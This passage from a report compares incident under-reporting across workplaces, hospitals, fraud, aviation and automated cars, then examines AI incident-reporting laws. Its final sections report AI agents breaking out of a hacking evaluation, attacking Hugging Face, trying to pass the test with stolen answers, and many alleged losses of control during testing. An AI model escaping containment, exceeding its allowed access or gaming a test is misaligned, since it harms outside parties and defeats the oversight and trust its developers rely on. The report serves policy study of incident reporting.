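| Not in the survey | 48,579 | 15,654 (estimated) |

The survey missed 61% of the cases that were on at least one list, and an estimated 68% when the researchers included cases on neither. Rosenman and colleagues suspected that a case on one list was more likely to be on the other, which would put the true figure above 68%.

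The researchers made separate estimates for groups of similar injuries and workplaces, which added up to about 95,000 cases a year. Applying the formula once to the combined figures would have given about 140,000. The estimate of what both lists missed therefore depends heavily on the grouping, but the 61% does not depend on the formula.

Rosenman and colleagues then applied the 68% undercount to every work injury and illness in Michigan, including those with no time off, and estimated about 869,000 cases a year, three times the official 282,000. A cruder comparison, which matched companies instead of people, suggested that the survey had caught 74% of all cases. It probably understated the gap, because it treated reports from the same company as if they concerned the same people. The 61% is therefore firmer evidence than the total of 869,000.

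Rosenman and colleagues cite checks of employers' records that found, perhaps surprisingly, that employers were more likely to leave out injuries that led to lost working days than injuries in general. In Massachusetts and Missouri in 1987, employers failed to record 25% of injuries that led to lost working days, compared with 10% of all injuries. A nationwide check in 1998 found a similar difference.

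Many workplace injuries go unreported even when employers have a direct legal duty to report them. Since September 2015, Michigan employers have had 24 hours to tell the state's workplace safety regulator when an employee stays overnight in hospital after a sudden injury or illness caused by work. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared these reports with hospital records for 2016 to 2018. The employer reports covered 1,260 workers and the hospital records 2,238, with 611 workers in both. Employers had therefore reported 43.6% of the 2,887 known cases.

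Applying the formula to these lists gives a total of about 4,615, of which employers reported 27%. The true total may be higher, because the hospitals found most of their cases by checking whether workers' compensation was due to pay. An employer that hid an injury from both its insurer and the regulator could therefore keep it off both lists.

The outside record also had gaps, since the hospital list lacked 649 of the injuries that employers had reported. Employers reported another 257 cases that the rule did not cover, such as heart attacks and car crashes, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the rule.

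Small employers were the least likely to comply. Rosenman, Reilly and Wang (2024), in *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data*, give these reporting rates for Michigan:

| Employers | Hospitalisations reported | Amputations reported |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 42% |
| Large | 68% | 68% |
| Small | 33% | 18% |
| Unionised | Not given | 93% |

Employers may fail to report an injury because, for example, they don't know about the rule or the injury, doubt that work caused it, or want to avoid higher insurance costs. Only the last of these clearly involves a choice to conceal.

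Missing reports can leave other workers in danger. Reilly and colleagues report that inspectors visited 465 workplaces where an employee had been hospitalized and the hazard seemed correctable. At 246 of them, the employer had still not corrected the hazard.

The United States stopped relying on employers alone to count deaths at work. A 1987 review found that the official estimates missed half of sudden deaths at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then set up a census that combines several sources and can include a death even if the employer never reports it.

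### Drug reactions and harm in hospitals

Medicine has an unusually good record to check incident reports against, because hospitals write down what happens to patients for other reasons. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had searched intensively for harmful reactions to medicines and checked how many had been reported to an official system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

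Severe reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious or severe reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious or severe reactions was 95%. Reporting rates also vary widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

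The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much patient harm hospitals record. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started from the files of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and had Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans. Nurses and coders screened the files, and doctors then identified 302 cases in which treatment had caused harm, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. The hospitals answered questions about 293 of these cases, of which their incident reporting systems contained 40, or 14%.

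Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Four of the unreported deaths were from excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the other events. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought that staff had not seen them as reportable, often because there was no obvious error or because the harm was slight or a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, and the administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed that a colleague would report them. The administrators were explaining other people's behavior and had some reason to prefer innocent explanations.

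The pattern of reports partly supports them. Staff had reported every patient fall, which safety campaigns often emphasise, but only one of 17 catheter-related harms. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, and none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. A higher penalty for concealment would do little to make staff report harm they don't recognise. Likewise, an engineer at an AI company who thinks an agent's odd behaviour is an ordinary bug won't report it as an incident.

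HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Its July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. Of 266 harm events, hospitals captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the rest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than other events. For 46% of the missed events, staff did not consider the event to be harm, and for 18%, recording it was not standard practice at the hospital.

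The rise from 14% to 35% does not show that staff had become more willing to report, because the earlier study counted only incident reports and the later one counted events that any system had picked up. Most of the 94 events came to light through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring of patients.

Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the authorities, but the hospitals reported only five. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay, according to a September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page.

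### Corporate fraud and cyber-attacks

People who commit fraud try not to leave a record of it, so there is no equivalent of a patient's file to review. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, looked instead for firms that had suddenly come under closer scrutiny. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal indictment, and all its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to expose any fraud that Andersen had missed, because they might otherwise be blamed for it.

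If Andersen's former clients were no more dishonest than other firms, any extra fraud found among them must be due to the extra scrutiny. Suppose investigators found fraud at 9% of these clients and at 3% of other firms. Ordinary scrutiny would then have caught at most a third of the fraud, and possibly less, because even the new auditors may have missed some.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, by Dyck and colleagues, estimates that only one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. Its abstract also estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The detection estimate relies on the extra scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients received after the audit firm collapsed. Its weak point is the assumption that those clients were no more fraudulent than other firms to begin with. If they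 were, ordinary scrutiny catches more than a third of frauds.

A similar comparison could work for companies that use AI agents. A regulator could replace the auditors at a random group of companies and see whether the new auditors find more incidents than existing auditors find at the other companies. Choosing the companies at random would remove doubt about whether the two groups were alike.

Cyber-attacks are closer to AI incidents, because a company usually knows more about an attack than anyone outside it. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, but by 0.7% for disclosed attacks. An earlier version by Amir and Levi put the fall for withheld attacks at 2.6%. Its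 main hypothesis was that firms disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones.

The results fit that hypothesis, but a fall in the share price is an imperfect measure of severity because investors may also have been punishing the firm for hiding the attack. Outsiders are probably more likely to discover large attacks than small ones, so the withheld attacks in the study may be worse than withheld attacks in general. The study also cannot provide an under-reporting rate, because it has no data on attacks that nobody discovered.

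The reporting inequality predicts this pattern for costly incidents that leave little trace outside the firm, and AI incidents can be missing from company filings for the same reason. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading where firms had withheld news of attacks. Managers were more likely to trade before disclosure when the threshold for disclosure depended on their own discretion than when state law clearly required a report. Such trading suggests that the managers knew about the attack and expected the news to lower the share price.

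### Aviation's confidential reports

In aviation, regulators try to give people less reason to stay silent about their mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States can report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system, but the reports are collected by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

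A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a form with a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call for details. They then remove anything that would identify the pilot and return the strip with a date stamp as proof that the pilot filed a report. NASA publishes many of the anonymous accounts and warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

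FAA rules also bar the agency from using a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the error from another source, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years. This waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

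In terms of the reporting inequality, filing a report has almost no downside for the pilot and removes most of the penalty for being caught. Pilots therefore have the strongest motive to report errors that someone else may have noticed, such as a wrong altitude that appeared on a controller's radar. Reporting an error that only the pilot knows about brings no such benefit, although many pilots may still do it for the sake of safety.

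The number of reports does not measure the number of errors, because reporting is voluntary, pilots who know about the immunity may report more than others, and several people may describe the same event. NASA warns against using the database to infer how common a problem is. Thousands of reports about one runway would show that pilots keep having trouble there, but not that it is more dangerous than a runway with fewer reports.

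Confidentiality also makes it harder to measure how many incidents go unreported. Reilly and colleagues could match employers' reports to hospital records because both had names and dates. Researchers outside NASA cannot do this with its anonymized reports, although NASA's staff could in principle compare the reports with radar data before removing identifying details.

AI companies would get less protection from anonymity than pilots do. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a detailed account of an incident might identify the company and even the team. The body that collects the reports would have to keep some of them secret or publish them with less detail.

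Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a compromise in which AI companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events and could volunteer lesser ones. They warn that broad or ambiguous duties could discourage reporting or swamp the system with poor reports. The evidence from hospitals and cyber-attacks supports compulsory reporting of severe events, since some severe events went unreported. It also supports defining those events precisely.

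### Why more reports can be good news

As with counts of AI incidents, a rise in reports may reflect fuller reporting instead of more harm. Ten of the administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed for its 2012 study said data from their reporting systems could be hard to interpret for reasons like this. For example, a hospital's reports of harm could double from 14 to 28 even as actual harm events fell from 100 to 80. A regulator that punished the hospital for the increase would discourage its staff from reporting.

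A second record helps to show whether a rise in employers' reports reflects more incidents or greater candour. In Michigan, employers reported 370 hospitalisations in 2016 and 484 in 2018, an increase of 31%. Known hospitalisations from the two records combined grew by 22%, from 880 to 1,075. The share that employers reported rose only from 42% to 45%, a change that could have been due to chance, so greater candour explains little of the increase in reports.

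When there is no second record, the mix of reports gives a weaker clue. Suppose an AI company's reports rise from 20 to 60 a year, but the number of incidents that outsiders would have noticed anyway stays at five. The company has probably become more open, lowered its reporting threshold or improved its detection. If those incidents had also tripled, greater danger would be the more likely explanation.

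### What seems to raise reporting

The sectors' under-reporting rates differ partly because the studies measured different things:

| Incidents | Reports | Second source | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions | Official reporting systems | Intensive searches for reactions | 94% (median) |
| Hospital harm, 2008 | Staff incident reports | Doctors' review of files | 86% |
| Hospital harm, 2018 | Any hospital surveillance | Review of files | 49%, with 16% unclear |
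| Work injuries, over seven days off | Survey of employers | Compensation claims | 61% to 68% |
| Work injuries, overnight hospital stay | Compulsory employer reports | Hospital records | 56% of known cases |
| Corporate fraud | Frauds detected in normal times | Extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients | At least two-thirds |

The last row measures how often fraud goes undetected, since firms do not normally report their own fraud. The drug studies include reactions that doctors may have thought too minor to report. Still, the figures make it unreasonable to assume that AI operators report most of their incidents just because a reporting system exists.

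None of these studies tested a reporting rule by experiment, so the evidence on what works is indirect. A legal duty alone seems weak, since Michigan employers ignored or overlooked theirs in more than half the known cases. The hospital falls suggest that familiar, well-defined events are reported more often, although a fall is also easier to notice than a slow infection. Large and unionised employers report more. This may be because they have staff who know the rules, or because colleagues would object if the firm didn't report, but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

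The evidence most strongly supports using sources that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The census of workplace deaths and the hospitals' reviews of medical records both found cases that ordinary reporting missed. Aviation's combination of confidentiality, immunity and a neutral collector brings in reports that the FAA might never have received, but nobody knows what share of errors it captures or which of the three features matters most.

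To measure under-reporting, an AI regulator would therefore need a second list with enough detail to match incidents one by one. Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems for which such lists may exist, because the police, insurers and other drivers can each record a crash.

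## Crash reports and crash data from automated cars

An automated car acts without asking for approval, and its maker holds most of the data on what it did. Both are also true of the brokerage's agent. But cars crash in public, where outsiders can make their own records, and US companies have had to report automated-car crashes since 2021. Self-reporting should therefore work better for cars than for most other AI systems.

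### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced it that August, and the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. The order binds the carmakers, equipment makers and fleet operators that NHTSA lists in an attachment.

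The reporting requirement covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. A company must report a crash if the system was running at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without those 30 seconds, a company would not have to report a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

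| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month, except for some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less | No report |

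The five-day deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice includes information from any source, such as a news article or a lawsuit, even if unverified, so a company can't delay reporting while it investigates. But a company that hears of fewer crashes has fewer to report, which gives it an incentive not to look for them.

Crash reports are difficult to compare between carmakers because some companies learn of more crashes than others. Tesla's cars send crash data back to the company, so it may learn of crashes that a carmaker without this data would not hear about. If Tesla reported more crashes, that would not by itself show that its systems crash more often.

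The 2025 amendment relaxed the order in several ways, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Companies now have five days to report a death instead of one. They no longer have to file a report every month, so when a company files nothing for a month, an outsider can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. And when several companies share responsibility for a car, one report is usually enough. This saves duplicate work, but NHTSA loses a second account it could have compared with the first.

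Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. They must mark the exact words they want hidden in the narrative, and NHTSA may refuse. NHTSA publishes the rest, on the grounds that the police and existing crash databases already make most of that information available. The three items are among those a researcher would most need to work out why a car crashed.

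A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What Cruise told each authority

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

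Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Its leaders knew what had happened by the next morning, and more than 100 employees had heard about it before the company briefed officials that day. These findings come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services (Cruise, 2024). The table combines the report with later accounts from prosecutors and InsideEVs.

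| Audience | What Cruise showed or told it at first |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed to play the dragging. Cruise sent a full copy later that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise did not mention the dragging aloud. Its staff recalled playing the full video, but the DMV said it saw only part |
| Public Utilities Commission | Cruise's staff said the commission declined to watch the video. The commission said Cruise gave it no footage and withheld the dragging |
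| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise's staff |
| News media | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian |

Cruise also had to file a written report with NHTSA within a day. The form asked for details of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. It did not correct this in a second report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Commenting on Quinn Emanuel's findings, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the company's 30-day report did mention the dragging.

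NHTSA received an accurate video and a misleading written report on the same day. An official who watched the video closely could have seen what happened, but anyone who relied on the report would have believed that the car hit the woman and stopped.

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of not disclosing what its car did after the first impact. The agencies could discover the difference because Cruise had dealt with several of them. Auditors can similarly discover that an operator keeps two versions of a log by comparing the hashes they received.

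Cruise explained that it meant to let the "video speak for itself" (Quinn Emanuel report, quoted in Fortune, 2024). Staff expected officials to watch it and ask questions. Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the accident on their car instead of the Nissan. In its own summary, Cruise stressed that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the 3 October briefings. Cruise's openness with city officials supports this account, but it also shows that the staff at those meetings thought the dragging was worth discussing.

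Quinn Emanuel had unusually good access, reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current or former employees and contractors. But it did not interview the regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith points out that its report omits GM's internal discussions.

Prosecutors focused on the written report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding, which concerned the spoken briefings. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and file annual compliance reports, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charge for three years. They gave the company credit for publishing Quinn Emanuel's findings and sharing some privileged documents, although it had offered to cooperate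 only after learning that the government was investigating.

NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million that September, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Together with the $500,000 fine, these came to about $2.1 million. Losing its California permit and halting its operations probably cost Cruise far more. A company deciding whether to disclose a similar crash would have to consider that risk whether it disclosed or concealed the crash, because an honest report might also have led the DMV to suspend Cruise's permit.

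### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, before the Standing General Order existed, a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The Tesla's driver was using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, and had been looking for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

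The data dispute was about a "collision snapshot", a package of camera footage and other records that a Tesla creates when it crashes. The snapshot could show what Autopilot had detected before the impact. Tesla said during the case that it did not have the snapshot. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer and found signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla later found that copy on its servers.

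Tesla's lawyers said the company had not hidden the data and had believed it didn't have it. A large company can lose track of a file, so the episode doesn't prove deliberate concealment. Either way, the plaintiffs didn't have the data until their expert examined the computer. An auditor who is told that a record doesn't exist should therefore ask how the operator searched for it and whether another device or company might have a copy.

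In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and the driver two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and was speeding, and said it would appeal. The verdict doesn't show how much the missing data affected the award.

The Standing General Order would have helped only partly in such a case. It requires a company to state on its crash report whether data are available and to update that answer if it changes, but not to submit the data with the report. If Tesla sincerely believed it had no snapshot, it would have made the same mistake on the form.

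### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It had filed many of the reports in a single batch and others over time. The company attributed the delay to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

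The batch fits that explanation, because a company that fixes such a fault and then searches its old data will find many crashes at once. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent that September, NHTSA listed 123 possibly late reports and asked Tesla when it first received notice of each crash. Those dates matter because a report filed six months after a crash is on time if the company learned of the crash only that week.

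NHTSA had also received claims that customers had told Tesla about crashes that the company never reported. In September, the agency asked Tesla for a list of any such crashes. The revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), issued in October, dropped the list and asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not support. This matters because a company that uses its own data to dismiss complaints will miss the crashes that the data failed to capture.

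In the October letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had described the month before. According to the article's headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Tesla may have had a sound reason for not reporting the crash, such as evidence that its system was off, but NHTSA was asking because of the newspaper article.

Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. In January 2026 the company complained that answering several NHTSA investigations at once, including this one, was "unduly burdensome" and reduced the quality of its responses, according to Electrek (2026). For one of the other investigations, it still had to review 8,313 records by hand and could manage about 300 a day. NHTSA gave it five more weeks. The audit of late reports was apparently still open after 3 April 2026, when TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon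 Probe* (2026) listed it among five continuing federal investigations, but TParts is a parts vendor's blog and therefore weak evidence of NHTSA's position.

A separate investigation gives some support to both Tesla's explanation and NHTSA's concern. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) recorded Tesla's statement that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA thought this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it was studying. If so, some crashes went unreported because Tesla did not recognise them, and much of the harm in hospitals went unreported for the same reason.

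### What the duty to report achieved

The visibility investigation began with crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. In October 2024, NHTSA noticed that four reported crashes had involved Full Self-Driving, a Tesla Level 2 system, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. Without these reports, four crashes in different places might never have attracted attention. By March 2026, NHTSA had found nine such crashes and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis. The model years under investigation included about 2.4 million cars.

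One of the nine crashes in the same investigation killed a person on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024, almost seven months later. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. An earlier report would have let NHTSA start asking questions sooner, though the timing doesn't prove that it would have led to an earlier update.

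The reporting duty also allowed prosecutors to charge Cruise over a false report. An evasive press statement about the dragging would not have broken the same rule. NHTSA could judge Tesla's late reports against the order's deadlines.

In all three cases, however, outsiders supplied something that the company's report did not. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, NHTSA asked about the crash that killed four people after reading about it in a newspaper, and the Benavides plaintiffs needed an expert to find the snapshot. NHTSA's separate investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving relied even more on outsiders. According to Electrek, the agency had 80 documented violations by December 2025, of which 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and four from the media. Tesla may have had no duty to report most of the violations in the drivers'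 complaints, since the Standing General Order covers crashes and not near misses.

None of these figures gives an under-reporting rate. To estimate one by comparing them with police or insurance records, researchers would have to find out whether the system was running in each car. The maker may be the only one who knows that, and NHTSA says on its crash-data page that companies have sometimes misreported which type of system a car had.

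## What AI laws require operators to report

US federal rules require companies that run driverless cars to report many crashes that injure nobody. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, have no such federal duty, and the state laws that cover them mostly require a report only after an injury or enormous damage.

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Three US states have since passed their own laws.

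| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State authorities | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Start of 2027 |
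| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | Promptly | National market surveillance authorities | Little effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
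| US securities rules | Public companies | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors, through a public filing | 2023 |

Fischer and Presta give the state deadlines. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the duty in Article 73, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reporting safety incidents and correcting the causes, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

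The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). In the EU, a model developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the legal news site Mondaq. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, which would greatly increase c, the extra cost of concealment in the reporting inequality.

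Some of the deadlines depend on what the company knows or decides. California's 24-hour deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely reads its logs can report later. The securities deadline starts only when the company concludes that the incident is material.

The brokerage would probably not have to file a report under any of these laws. It doesn't develop a frontier model, its agent is probably not a high-risk system, and forty small trades are unlikely to matter to investors even if the firm is publicly listed.

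### The four kinds of "critical safety incident"

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) applies the three states' shared definition to the breach in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm.

| Category | The Hugging Face breach |
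|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, resulting in death or "bodily injury" | No death or injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or "bodily injury" | OpenAI arguably lost control, but there was no death or injury |
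| Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

An incident must meet three conditions to fall into the fourth category. First, the model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

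The deception must also happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition.

They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. The agents did show that they could attack a company without human direction, but most improvements in AI models also increase the damage the models could do.

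Suppose a company's lawyer thinks the first two conditions are each 70% likely to apply and the third 30%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that the company must report is about 15%. The lawyer would also need to know what the agents did and why, which is much of what a regulator would hope to learn from the report.

California officials concluded that the breach did not reach the threshold, GovAI reported. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met it by the end of November. Yet California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. The third category entitles the state to a report of such an event only if it killed or injured someone.

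### Why a harm threshold brings in little news

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year, and ten of them injure someone. Outsiders would hear about nine of those ten anyway, from victims, the police or journalists, but about only nine of the 90 harmless ones. A law that requires reports of injuries would reveal only one incident that outsiders would otherwise have missed, while a law that covered all 100 incidents would reveal 82.

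The numbers are invented, but the reporting inequality gives a reason to expect this pattern. A legal duty makes the most difference when exposure is unlikely, as it usually is for an incident that harms nobody outside the company.

Harm-based reports still have some value, because people may know about an injury without knowing that an AI system contributed to it. A regulator can also find a pattern in events that seemed unrelated, as NHTSA did with four Tesla crashes in glare and dust. But carmakers have to include much more detail in their reports. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state AI laws require little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary.

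A harm threshold also means that the state learns of a problem later. If ten agents escape from their test environments before an eleventh injures someone, operators must report only the eleventh escape to the state.

### What companies tell their investors

US securities rules serve investors, so they require companies to disclose what matters financially. A public company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a material cybersecurity incident, along with its likely effect on the business. The same incident can matter much less to investors if the company is larger. A $100 million loss is 10% of the value of a $1 billion company, but 0.005% of the value of a $2 trillion one. Damage to a company's reputation can make a small loss material, but the company makes the first judgment about that too.

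A 2026 study of US securities filings covered 307 AI incidents at 21 companies. The filings specifically described only four of the incidents, or 1.3%. Counting mentions of related legal consequences raises the total to seven, or 2.3%.

An investor who relied on the filings would have missed nearly all the incidents that journalists had found. Journalists tend to cover the more serious or unusual cases, so the filings may describe an even smaller share of all incidents. Because the sample came from press reports, it included only incidents that were already public, and the study can't show how many the companies kept secret. It also doesn't show that the companies broke the rules, because many of the incidents may have been immaterial or unrelated to cybersecurity.

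Other US laws cover particular kinds of harm. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a security breach exposes certain personal data, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its AI. Neither would clearly require a developer to disclose that an agent had escaped from a test if the escape exposed no one's data.

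### The EU's first requests for information

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the European Commission about their summer incidents before the public heard of them (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the AI Act required that report.

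The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August and first used them later that month. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about their security, use of outside testers and monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq.

In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv points out that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the missing report doesn't prove a violation.

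Accounts differ on whether the Commission is investigating the two companies or only asking them questions. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, repeated the claim without independently verifying it. In the remarks she quoted, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, mentioned only requests for information. Fischer and Presta also wrote in late November that the AI Office had opened an investigation.

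Virkkunen's later remarks support the narrower description. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about specific incidents. In Lisbon a few days later, she said that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She did not announce one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that, as of late November, the Commission was still gathering information from AI companies.

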